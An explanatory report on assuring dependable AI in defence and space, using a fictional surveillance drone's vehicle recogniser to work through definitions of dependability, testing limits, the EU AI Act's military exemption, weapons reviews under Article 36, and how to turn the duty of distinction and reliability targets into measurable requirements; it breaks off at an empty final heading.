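# Dependable AI in Defence and Space: Robustness, Legal Compliance and Assurance

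## What dependable AI means and why it is hard to assure

Dependable AI is artificial intelligence that users can justifiably rely on to work correctly, safely, securely and lawfully in a stated setting. It matters especially to armed forces and space agencies because they use AI where nobody can quickly correct a mistake and, in the military case, where an opponent is trying to cause one. The subject draws on dependable computing, the branch of engineering behind railway signalling and aircraft autopilots, and on machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The two fit together badly because engineers in dependable computing gain confidence in a program largely by understanding how it works, and nobody understands a large trained model in that way.

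A surveillance drone with a camera circles over contested countryside. The drone and the figures in this example are fictional. An image recogniser on board searches each frame and puts a box around anything it classes as a military vehicle. An operator on the ground sees the boxes and decides what to do about them. The recogniser is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with 40 million adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers tuned the weights on 200,000 labelled pictures, most of them from summer. The network and the code that resizes the frames and filters the boxes form a machine-learning component, which engineers treat as one part of the larger system. What would justify the operator in relying on those boxes?

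### Where the definitions come from

The vocabulary of dependability is older than modern AI. A joint committee of two computing bodies began work on it in 1980, and engineers still use the version that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". An operator who has come to rely on the boxes after a quiet month has trust, which the taxonomy treats as accepted dependence, but a quiet month does little to justify it. They add a second definition as a practical test, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Dependability is therefore a matter of degree, and someone has to specify what level of failure is acceptable.

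Dependability covers five attributes: availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (no catastrophic consequences), integrity (no improper alterations) and maintainability. Security shares availability and integrity with dependability and adds confidentiality.

They also distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the departure from correct service that reaches the user. Suppose the drone's training pictures show almost no vehicles under snow. That gap is a fault, which stays dormant until snow falls. The network then computes a low score for a half-covered truck, which is an error, and no box appears on the operator's screen, which is a failure. If a radar had detected the truck and triggered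 the box anyway, the error would not have caused a failure. Avižienis and colleagues also recognise that a system can fully meet its specification and still fail because the specification described the job badly.

The word "dependable" entered British military policy with the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936. The ministry wrote it to turn a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, into duties for the staff who commission, develop and use AI. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory duty and "should" a recommended one. Its first example of a system in scope is recognition software for surveillance, the kind the drone uses. Dependability here means how far a user can rely on a system to operate safely, securely and correctly in a given context, which includes the mission, the environment and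 the part that humans play. Recognition software can therefore be dependable over farmland in summer but not over a town in January.

The ministry asks that confidence in a system match the reliance people place on it, but it offers no scale of dependability. It leaves the judgement to risk owners, who accept responsibility for whatever risk remains. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools do not yet exist. It tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

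The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), the main European document, is a white paper by a working group of experts from industry, academia and some defence ministries, who did most of the work as volunteers. It is meant to inform later research and the agency's action plan on AI, and it binds no member state. It is useful as a catalogue of what European specialists think matters. Its annex lists 45 properties, from accountability to sustainability. Dependability is number 42, defined by an international standard as the "ability to perform as and when required", and the annex suggests measuring failure rates and counting faults. This is much narrower than the older sense used by Avižienis and colleagues, in which dependability includes reliability, safety and other properties. The annex lists dependability alongside those properties and leaves out the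 need for justification.

### Reliability and robustness

The sources differ on the neighbouring terms too.

| Term | Avižienis and colleagues | UK Ministry of Defence | European Defence Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | Service that users can justifiably trust | How far a user can rely on safe, secure and correct operation in a context | Performing as and when required |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Behaviour that achieves the intended outcomes within acceptable limits | Consistently correct outputs during operation |
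| Robustness | Not one of the five attributes | Appropriate response to inputs outside the intended design | Intended level of performance under any circumstances |

The disagreement over robustness has practical consequences. When the drone flies into thick smoke, the recogniser is robust under the British definition if it responds appropriately, for instance by marking the frame as unusable and alerting the operator. Under the European definition, it must keep finding vehicles as well as it did in clear air, which is impossible with any camera. A contract that demanded "robustness" without defining it would invite a dispute the first time the drone performed poorly.

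The annex makes the distinction between reliability and robustness even less clear. Its measures of reliability include resistance to maliciously altered inputs and the ability to recognise data unlike the training data, so the same test could count towards either property. The British ministry deals with hostile action mainly under security. A workable division is to use reliability for how consistently a system performs its task correctly under the conditions it was designed for, and robustness for how well it copes with disturbed, unusual or hostile inputs. The ministry cautions that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its operating domain (the stated conditions in which it is meant to work) or guarantee that it will be free of errors inside that domain.

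### Dependable, trustworthy and responsible

"Trustworthy" is usually a broader term than "dependable". *Dependable AI*, from the German software-engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, starts from the European Commission's guidelines, under which trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. It places dependability under robustness, as technical robustness that also complies with laws and standards. The European white paper also treats dependability as one part of trustworthiness.

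According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, specialists in dependable computing regard "dependability" and "trustworthiness" as synonyms. Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless use the two words to name rival strategies. The trustworthiness perspective is to seek confidence in the AI component itself, through careful training, fine-tuning and testing. Their own dependability perspective is to trust that component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can catch its errors.

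"Responsible" describes the people and institutions around a system more than the system itself. The British policy has five ethical principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability), and only the last is mainly about engineering. Using a recogniser that finds vehicles very well would still be irresponsible if no named person answered for its use. The ministry therefore refuses to publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does.

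### Why learned software defeats ordinary assurance

Assurance is the planned work that gives justified confidence in claims about a system. Much of it is verification, which checks that the system meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks that it meets its users' real needs. The drone's team would verify the recogniser by showing that it finds the required share of vehicles in pictures it has never processed. They would validate it by testing in an exercise whether operators locate vehicles sooner with the boxes than without them. A recogniser can pass verification but fail validation, for example if it produces so many false boxes that operators stop looking at them.

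Verification of ordinary software depends on traceability. Engineers start with a requirement for the whole system, such as "alert the operator to military vehicles in the search area". From it they derive high-level software requirements, which state what the program must do, and then low-level ones, which state how. They link each low-level requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to tests of those lines, so an auditor can check why any line exists and where the program fulfils any requirement.

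Machine learning breaks this chain at the low level, as the Ministry of Defence acknowledges. No one can write down how to recognise a truck in terms of pixels, which is why developers use a neural network. No single weight carries out the requirement about trucks, because all 40 million contribute a little to every output, and the next round of training may change them all. The ministry instead has developers show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. This link is weaker because the proof rests on a collection of pictures that may have unnoticed gaps, rather than on code that an engineer can read.

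A model's behaviour depends on its training data in ways that are hard to see. The ministry warns in its guidance on synthetic data that a model can pick up on features a human would ignore. If most military trucks in the drone's training pictures stand on dirt tracks, the network may rely partly on the tracks to recognise the trucks. Test pictures from the same collection share this pattern, so the network passes the test but may fail when the enemy parks on tarmac. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. Retraining on new pictures may fix the problem, but a network can lose an old skill while it gains a new one, so the ministry requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after every update.

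AI may also fail without warning. Conventional programs often contain explicit checks that reject an input outside the expected range. A plain image classifier has no such check, so it computes a score for any picture, including one unlike anything in its training, and the score can be high and wrong. When the system on the drone misses a truck, that patch of the screen looks exactly like an empty field. Developers can add detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but somebody has to assure those detectors too, and the ministry doubts that anyone could feasibly identify every possible input outside the intended design. The ministry writes that AI is useful where the range of inputs is too large and complex for traditional software. Such a range is also too large to test exhaustively.

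Careful people disagree about how much this matters. The ministry holds that a team unable to explain an individual output can still measure the system's overall performance and judge its risk on that basis. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot support very high levels of confidence. For the most critical computer systems, they note, engineers typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, and they achieve this by combining test results with a near-complete understanding of the design. Engineers do not have that understanding of a trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent gains in AI reliability but say these do not amount to assurance, which requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound.

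The ministry's view is sound for functions that can tolerate occasional errors, but Bloomfield and Rushby are right about those that cannot, because showing that failures are very rare takes too many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent demand, it survives *n* demands without failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a team therefore needs roughly 3/*p* trials in a row without a failure. For a rate of one in twenty, that is about 60 trials, which a team can run in an afternoon, but for one in a billion it is three billion. The trials must also be independent and typical of real use. A thousand consecutive frames of the same parked truck provide little more evidence than one frame.

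Their remedy, a simple and well-understood guard around the AI, is hard to apply to the drone because a guard that could tell whether the recogniser had missed a truck would itself need to detect trucks. They accept that perception in general poses this problem, and conclude that engineers need a mixture of both perspectives. Makers of civil vehicles face the same problem. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists data-driven components among the things that make safety-critical embedded systems harder to design. The British ministry calls the remaining doubt "assurance risk", the risk that the assurance process itself falls short, and forbids teams to adopt AI where that risk is too great.

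### Safety-critical and mission-critical functions

A function is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage, and mission-critical if its failure can defeat the purpose of the operation. The drone's autopilot is safety-critical because a fault there can drop the aircraft on a village. While the recogniser only draws boxes for an operator who has other sources to check, it is mission-critical, because a missed truck spoils the reconnaissance. The category depends on how the software is used, so the same trained model becomes safety-critical if commanders begin to choose targets from its boxes. If it then labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle, the farmer may be killed.

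The ministry separates such harm from the intended military effect of a weapon, so a strike on the tractor is a safety failure but a strike on a lawful target is not. The two kinds of criticality can also conflict. A failed train is usually safe once it stops, but a recogniser that switches itself off whenever its output is uncertain avoids causing harm only by detecting nothing. Designers have to decide for each function whether it should fail safe or keep operating in some reduced form.

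Civil aviation is conservative about where it uses AI. In Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, Fateh Kaakai, a researcher at the company who co-wrote the European white paper, points out that flight control systems on commercial aircraft contain no AI, and that the EU's aviation safety agency does not currently envisage authorising it for the most critical functions. He considers AI suitable for object detection and decision support, which would cover the drone's recogniser, at least while it only advises.

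### The claim to be a critical emerging technology

The evidence that AI in general is a critical emerging technology for Europe is better than the evidence for dependable AI in particular, although advocates often present dependable AI as one. *A technology foresight exercise to support further EU policy developments* (Farinha, Vesnic Alujevic and Hristova, 2023), published by the European Commission's research centre, reports an exercise in which participants listed 46 emerging and disruptive technologies relevant to space, defence and related civil industries. They then picked out four for particular attention: quantum communications and cryptography, space platforms, integrated photonics, and nuclear micro-reactors. AI's absence from the four does not show that it is unimportant, since they stood out for combining high impact with a high probability that the EU would come to depend on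 others. But the exercise cannot support a claim that dependable AI is one of Europe's top priorities.

The European Commission's *The EU Observatory of Critical Technologies* also formally defines a critical technology as one that Europe cannot obtain freely, that is needed for space, defence or public order, that has several uses, that is a component, a subsystem or a method for making them, and that has a clearly identified function and performance. A specific recogniser chip or test tool might qualify. Dependability in general fits the definition poorly because it is a quality of a whole system in a particular setting, not a part that someone can buy. AI fits more easily into other official lists. The European Defence Agency names it among six emerging and disruptive technologies, while NATO's list has nine entries, and *CNTR Monitor*, a review of technology and arms control, finds no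 consensus on which technologies count as emerging and disruptive.

### The order of the work

To make a system such as the drone's recogniser dependable, a team first turns the applicable laws into requirements. It sets a risk level and a reliability target, chooses standards and a development process, defines the operating domain and prepares the data. Then it tests robustness and adds safeguards against the errors that remain. It sets out the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for its stated use, and submits it for approval. Once the system is in service, the team monitors it and seeks approval again when the system or its surroundings change. This routine needs changes for spacecraft, which engineers can seldom reach for repair, and for general-purpose models from outside suppliers, whose training data the buyer may never see.

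## Finding the laws that apply and turning them into requirements

The laws that govern the drone's recogniser depend on how it is used. If an army flies the drone over a front line, the law of armed conflict applies. If a flood-rescue agency later borrows the same drone to look for stranded cars, EU product rules may apply instead, even though the model is unchanged. A team therefore has to list the uses, find the legal obligations that come with each, and rewrite those obligations as requirements that somebody can check.

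### Listing obligations by use, user and place

The list starts with a plain sentence for every foreseeable use, naming the operator, the location and the consequences of the output. The fictional drone might need four sentences. An army brigade flies it over farmland in wartime and passes sightings to its artillery. The manufacturer tests it above public roads at home. An allied army leases it. A civil agency borrows it after a flood. The last two uses are easy to forget, and the legal position is most likely to change with them.

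Which laws apply depends on what the drone is used for, who uses it and where. The law of armed conflict applies if its sightings are used in an attack, aviation law if it shares the sky with airliners, and data protection law if its camera films people or number plates. Treaties bind only the states that have joined them, so two allies can fly identical drones under different rules. More than one country's laws may matter, since the developers may have collected the pictures in one country, sold the drone in a second and flown it in a third. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that foreign rules on personal data may conflict with British ones, and it requires teams to tell everyone concerned about any control that keeps the use lawful.

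Next the team sorts the entries by legal force. Law applies whether or not a contract mentions it. A ministry's policy binds its own staff, but normally binds a supplier only through a contract. Voluntary principles bind nobody until someone copies them into a policy or a contract. A team that cannot meet a policy requirement in JSP 936 may tailor it and manage the extra risk, but it cannot tailor its obligations under the Geneva Conventions.

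JSP 936 adds few legal duties of its own. The main one is that staff must seek legal advice at the start of an AI project and again at any relevant stage, so that they identify and comply with all the national and international law that applies to the system and its data. The ministry also tells companies to get their own legal advice, including on data and intellectual property.

In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the defence department. The current text dates from January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The drone would not need this approval because it carries no weapon and engages no targets. Modulos' *AI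 governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a vendor's guide that already uses the EU's 2026 dates, still treats the directive as current, but this is weak evidence that nothing changed in 2025 or 2026. The department can amend the directive without a vote in Congress, so a supplier should make sure the contract specifies the exact version.

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, which the allies adopted in 2021, are even less binding. The six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They are alliance policy and, as Modulos notes, apply to companies through procurement and programme terms. Each is too general to test on its own. For example, traceability becomes testable once a contract requires the drone to store the frame, the score and the model version behind every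 alert.

### The EU AI Act and its military exclusion

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is binding, but Article 2(3) exempts much of defence. The text, reproduced on the law firm page Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public or private organisation. The European Commission's paraphrase, that the exemption covers systems "exclusively designed" for those purposes, is misleading. The exemption depends on how a system is marketed and used, so a drone designed for the military is no longer exempt once a civilian agency starts flying it.

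Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own. *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act covers the mixed cases, and it applies to the drone as follows.

| What happens to the recogniser | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The maker sells it only to armies, which use it only for defence | Outside the Act |
| An army lends it to a flood-rescue agency, even temporarily | Inside; the agency should ensure compliance unless the system already complies |
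| The maker sells it to both armies and police forces | Inside; the maker should ensure compliance, though the armies' own use stays outside |
| An army buys a civilian traffic counter and uses it for reconnaissance | The army's use is outside; the civilian product stays inside |

The British directive fills the gap left by the last row. When the ministry buys a civilian robotic system for military use, its staff must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker designed for and those of war, and test for any drop in performance. For example, a traffic counter used only on motorways has not been exposed to camouflage nets or to an opponent trying to make it fail.

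The Act's heavy duties fall mainly on "high-risk" systems, so a system can be covered by the Act without facing them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, describes two routes into that class, one through product safety and one through the Act's list of sensitive uses in Annex III. A tool that spots stranded cars probably qualifies by neither route, but a police version that identifies people might well qualify by the second. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to unmanned civil aircraft, but the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

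The timetable moved in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

- 2 February 2025: the original bans on certain practices began to apply, and further bans followed on 2 December 2026.
- 2 August 2026: the Act's general date of application.
- 2 December 2027: duties for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses.
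- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products.

A high-risk system already on the market before the duties start to apply to it is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If a police force buys a high-risk version of the recogniser in 2027, the exemption therefore lasts only about three years.

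Critics find the boundary unsatisfactory. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius warns that the line between civilian and military AI is blurring and that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. The line is blurring, but the recital does cover several dual-use cases, even though the term never appears in the corresponding article of the Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* raises a harder problem: national security falls outside the Act and public security falls inside it, but the two are difficult to tell apart. A drone that watches a port for saboteurs could be serving either purpose. It is safer to record the purpose before the flight and to prepare for the Act wherever that purpose is arguable.

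The recital justifies the exclusion partly by saying that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. That holds for weapons, which have their own review process, but it is less convincing for other military AI. A program that schedules ambulances for an army falls outside both the Act and weapons review, so only the ministry's internal policy protects the wounded from its errors.

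### Civil spacecraft and state liability

The AI Act has no general exemption for space. It can cover AI on a commercial imaging satellite if the supplier sells the system in the Union or if people in the Union use its output. A satellite that serves both a defence ministry and crop insurers is in the same position as the drone sold to armies and police. Neither of the high-risk lists names spacecraft, so most on-board functions, such as discarding cloudy pictures, carry few duties, although AI that protects critical digital infrastructure could be high-risk. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, which should include those on many science probes.

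Treaties matter more for space, and they bind states. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so a victim need not prove fault. Liability for damage in space, such as a collision between satellites, does depend on fault. "Launching state" includes any state that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility, so several states may be liable for the same damage.

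The best-known claim arose in 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and settled for three million in 1981.

The fault standard is the interesting one for AI because the Convention does not define fault. Suppose a satellite steers itself to avoid debris and hits another satellite. Lawyers would probably argue over whether the operator had tested the steering software properly and what the operator knew when it let the software act alone. A team can prepare for that argument by requiring the satellite to record the data behind every manoeuvre and the operator to keep the test results for the exact software version that flew. If the damage were on the ground, the same evidence would not excuse the launching state, though it might help decide who ultimately pays.

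The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would add common rules on safety, resilience and environmental impact. It will not be binding until the Parliament and the Council adopt it, and its duties would start in 2030. The proposal would exclude space objects used exclusively for defence or national security, an exemption similar to the AI Act's. Designers of a satellite for launch in the 2030s should add the Space Act to their list as a likely future obligation and name someone to follow the negotiations.

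### A weapons review, step by step

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish the results. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

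The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has recently tried to describe what such a review means for autonomous weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025) is a provisional draft, and no part of it counts as agreed until the whole text is. It is not binding, but it is the nearest thing to an agreed checklist.

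The drone carries no weapon, so a government might say that no review is due. That would be a mistake once its sightings feed artillery strikes, because the recogniser then forms part of how the army chooses what to attack. A review could run like this:

1. The reviewers fix what they are reviewing. They describe the recogniser, the drone, the guns and the expected use as one system, and they record the version of the network. A set of weights is neither lawful nor unlawful by itself.
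2. They look for a specific ban. Treaties prohibit blinding laser weapons, for example, and many states have also given up cluster munitions. No treaty bans image recognition, and the shells are ordinary.
3. They apply the general prohibitions. A weapon must not by its nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and it must not be inherently indiscriminate. The draft of the GGE on LAWS would also prohibit using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.
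4. They divide the legal judgements between people and software. The law of targeting requires distinction between military and civilian targets, proportionality between the expected civilian harm and the military advantage, and precautions in attack. The recogniser contributes to distinction. The other judgements stay with the commander, and so does the final decision on distinction.
5. They turn the software's contribution into measurable claims and examine the evidence. The draft calls for testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of use in operational environments.
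6. They decide, usually with conditions. They might approve the drone for open farmland from April to October, require a second source before any strike, and forbid its use over towns. Each condition goes into the specification.
7. They state what would reopen the review. The draft asks states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Retraining can do that without touching a line of code, so a sensible rule is that new weights at least trigger a check by the reviewers.

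The weak point of the process is that each government assesses its own work. The GGE on LAWS only encourages states to share their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

### Making the duty of distinction measurable

Engineers and lawyers find the fifth step the hardest to do together. The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to do everything feasible to verify a target. A recogniser only sorts pictures of vehicles into classes, so the team has to find out how much that sorting helps an operator comply with the law.

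The two obvious measures are the detection rate, which is the share of military vehicles that the recogniser flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of civilian vehicles that it flags by mistake. Suppose the fictional drone has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, both of which look respectable.

In an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military, it would flag 19 of the 20. It would also flag 2 per cent of the other 980, or about 20 civilian vehicles. The operator would therefore get about 39 alerts, roughly half of them wrong. This would happen without any malfunction, because civilian vehicles so outnumber military ones that a small percentage of them is about as many as nearly all the military ones.

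If a share *m* of the vehicles is military, and the recogniser has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, then the share of its alerts that are correct is *dm* / (*dm* + *f*(1 − *m*)). This share varies widely with *m*, even for the same recogniser.

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 91% |
| 20 | 19.0 | 19.6 | 51% |
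| 200 | 190.0 | 16.0 | 8% |

A test near a tank depot would produce results like those in the bottom row, but the drone might then operate in the conditions of the top row. A requirement for distinction is therefore nearly meaningless unless it specifies the expected mix of traffic.

If 20 in every 1,000 vehicles are military, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.2 per cent for nine out of ten alerts to be correct. That is a tenth of the invented drone's rate. To show it with 95 per cent confidence, the team would need to test the recogniser on about 1,500 independent civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The team could also use a stricter setting. If that cut false alarms to 0.2 per cent and detection to 80 per cent, the operator would see 16 correct alerts and about two wrong ones, but the drone would miss four military vehicles instead of one. A lawyer and a tactician may want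 different settings, because missing a tank is a military loss while attacking a bus is potentially a crime, so the specification should record who chose the setting.

An overall rate can also hide frequent errors on the vehicles that matter most in law. If 10 of the 980 civilian vehicles are ambulances and the recogniser flags half of them, the overall rate can still be 2 per cent. The requirement should set separate limits for ambulances, buses, farm machinery and anything else likely to carry civilians in that area.

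Even perfect sorting would not identify lawful targets, because "military vehicle" is not a legal category of target. An army ambulance with a red cross is a military vehicle, but the law protects it, while a civilian pickup carrying ammunition to the front may be a lawful target. The law depends on use and circumstances, which the operator has to judge because the recogniser measures only appearance. The specification can at least require the screen to show the original picture beside the box, although this does not ensure that operators will use it well.

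Most of the other duties convert more easily. These are possible entries for the fictional drone.

| Source and force | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (binding law) | Flag at most 2 in 1,000 civilian vehicles over farmland, with a separate limit for ambulances | Test flights over representative traffic |
| Precautions in attack (binding law) | Show the original picture and its age with every alert | Inspection and operator trial |
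| JSP 936 (policy) | Record legal advice at the start and at each relevant stage | Dated entries with a named adviser |
| NATO traceability (principle, if the contract adopts it) | Store the frame, score and model version for every alert | Reconstruction of a sample of old alerts |
| AI Act (binding only on civilian use) | Release no drone to a civilian user before a legal check | Audit of the loan procedure |

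None of these rows makes the recogniser itself responsible for obeying the law. That fits the view of the GGE on LAWS that international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict) places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines.

### Can a test threshold stand in for the law?

Some specialists want to go much further in turning laws into requirements. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that rules for military AI must be based on how models behave. They say existing frameworks offer broad principles such as human oversight but lack concrete mechanisms and metrics. They give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A reviewer who checks only that the policy mentions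 "distinction" would approve this model.

They propose closer oversight for any military system that meets two criteria. First, machine learning must be necessary to the system's function and bring risks such as misidentification or drift. Second, the system must contribute to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with or without human oversight. The drone meets both once its sightings inform strikes. It would not count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the GGE on LAWS draft, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. The behavioural test is better here because an advisory system with a high false-alarm rate can lead an army to the wrong target just as an autonomous one can.

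Simmons-Edler and colleagues, most of whom are AI researchers, wrote a position paper rather than an experimental study, and they conclude that AI researchers should have a larger role. They also do not propose a numerical threshold for legality. Their case still supports the best argument for thresholds, which is that a duty does not constrain designers if no test result could show that their system had breached it. Without a limit fixed in advance, the managers of a programme that is late and over budget will judge whatever performance it has achieved to be good enough.

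The best argument against setting an acceptable error rate is that the law governs each attack, while a rate describes thousands of cases. A commander who destroys a school bus cannot use the system's compliance with a 2 per cent error limit as a defence. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify each target with the information available at the time, and what is feasible changes from hour to hour. Proportionality is even harder to measure, because there is no accepted unit for comparing the military value of a bridge with civilian lives. Officers may also treat a minimum threshold as permission to use a system and stop checking it once it has passed.

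Every copy of a recogniser has the same blind spot, and an army may send out hundreds of copies before anybody notices it, whereas two tired soldiers at different checkpoints tend to make different mistakes. This weakens one defence of thresholds, that people make mistakes too and the law forgives reasonable ones.

The two arguments are largely compatible. Failing a numerical threshold can be enough to reject a system. If half the alerts are wrong and the plan is to fire on every alert, no legal argument can justify using it. Passing the threshold does not make an attack lawful, because the same 39 alerts may be a proper reason to look more closely but an improper list of targets. Reviewers should set numerical limits as conditions for considering use, but should not let anyone cite the numbers as a defence for a particular strike. Who picks the number remains unsettled, since neither the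 protocol nor the GGE on LAWS draft supplies one.

### The positions on a new treaty

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to block the mandate. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

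The opponents object for different reasons. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Türkiye made the legal point more precisely in a statement recorded in a UN transcript. It interpreted the references to human judgement and control in the group's final report as creating no standard beyond existing law, and did not accept that they require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

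On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, had told the experts in a working paper that their draft was a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. Afterwards, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that the ICRC and the UN want to prohibit both weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people.

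Supporters and opponents of a treaty disagree about whether existing law already contains what it would add. The opponents have a fair case on unpredictable weapons, since a commander who cannot foresee an attack's effects can hardly comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality. Their case is much weaker on weapons that target people, because existing law does not per se forbid a machine to select an enemy soldier. Supporters can also point out that a duty which every government interprets for itself, in secret reviews, offers little reassurance to anyone else. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", whereas CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called it "watered-down".

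A designer can use the GGE on LAWS draft without waiting for 2028. If the army later arms the drone and lets it engage targets by itself, several of the draft's measures translate directly into settings for the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Another measure would stop the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning. The simplest way to meet it is to freeze the weights before take-off. These limits take little effort to include while the aircraft is still being designed. Whatever the diplomats decide, they also help with the review that Article 36 already requires.

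## Setting the risk level and the reliability target

A limit such as two false alarms per 1,000 civilian vehicles is useful only if the team can explain why it chose that number and how much evidence it needs to show that the system meets the limit. Both depend on the harm an error could lead to and the safeguards against that harm.

### From a harm to a target

Setting the risk level and reliability target starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for the hazards AI introduces, and says it should cover failures in the training data. In HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, analysts consider what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that this list may need extra entries for AI, such as "is biased".

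An analyst using these prompts on the fictional drone would find at least four hazards. A wrong box around a bus could bring artillery fire on the passengers. A missing box could send a patrol into an ambush. A late box could direct fire at a position that a truck has left and a tractor now occupies. If the false boxes fall mostly on old green lorries, the farmers who drive them bear nearly all the risk.

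Parts that work individually can also combine badly. Suppose the commander requires a second source before any strike, and that source is another drone running the same network. Both drones mark the same tractor as a target for the same reason, and the commander mistakes their reports for independent confirmation.

The next step is to divide the tolerable risk between the recogniser and the checks on its alerts. Suppose the army sets a design limit of one wrongful strike per 10,000 alerts. This is an engineering limit and would not excuse any individual strike. Suppose also that the operator and the second source together stop 99 of every 100 wrong alerts, and that every wrong alert they miss leads to a strike. The recogniser can then be wrong in at most one alert in 100, because 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. But when only 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, about half its alerts are wrong.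 That gives one wrongful strike per 200 alerts, about 50 times the limit. Both calculations are optimistic, because smoke that confuses the network also blurs the operator's picture.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as the standard MIL-STD-882E, ranks the possible remedies for a hazard. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by design changes that reduce it, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. For the two worst classes of harm, programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone. For example, software that withholds the coordinates until someone logs a second source is an engineered feature, and so a stronger remedy than a rule that gunners wait for one. The risk that remains after these remedies, called the residual risk, goes to the risk owner.

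### The scales in use

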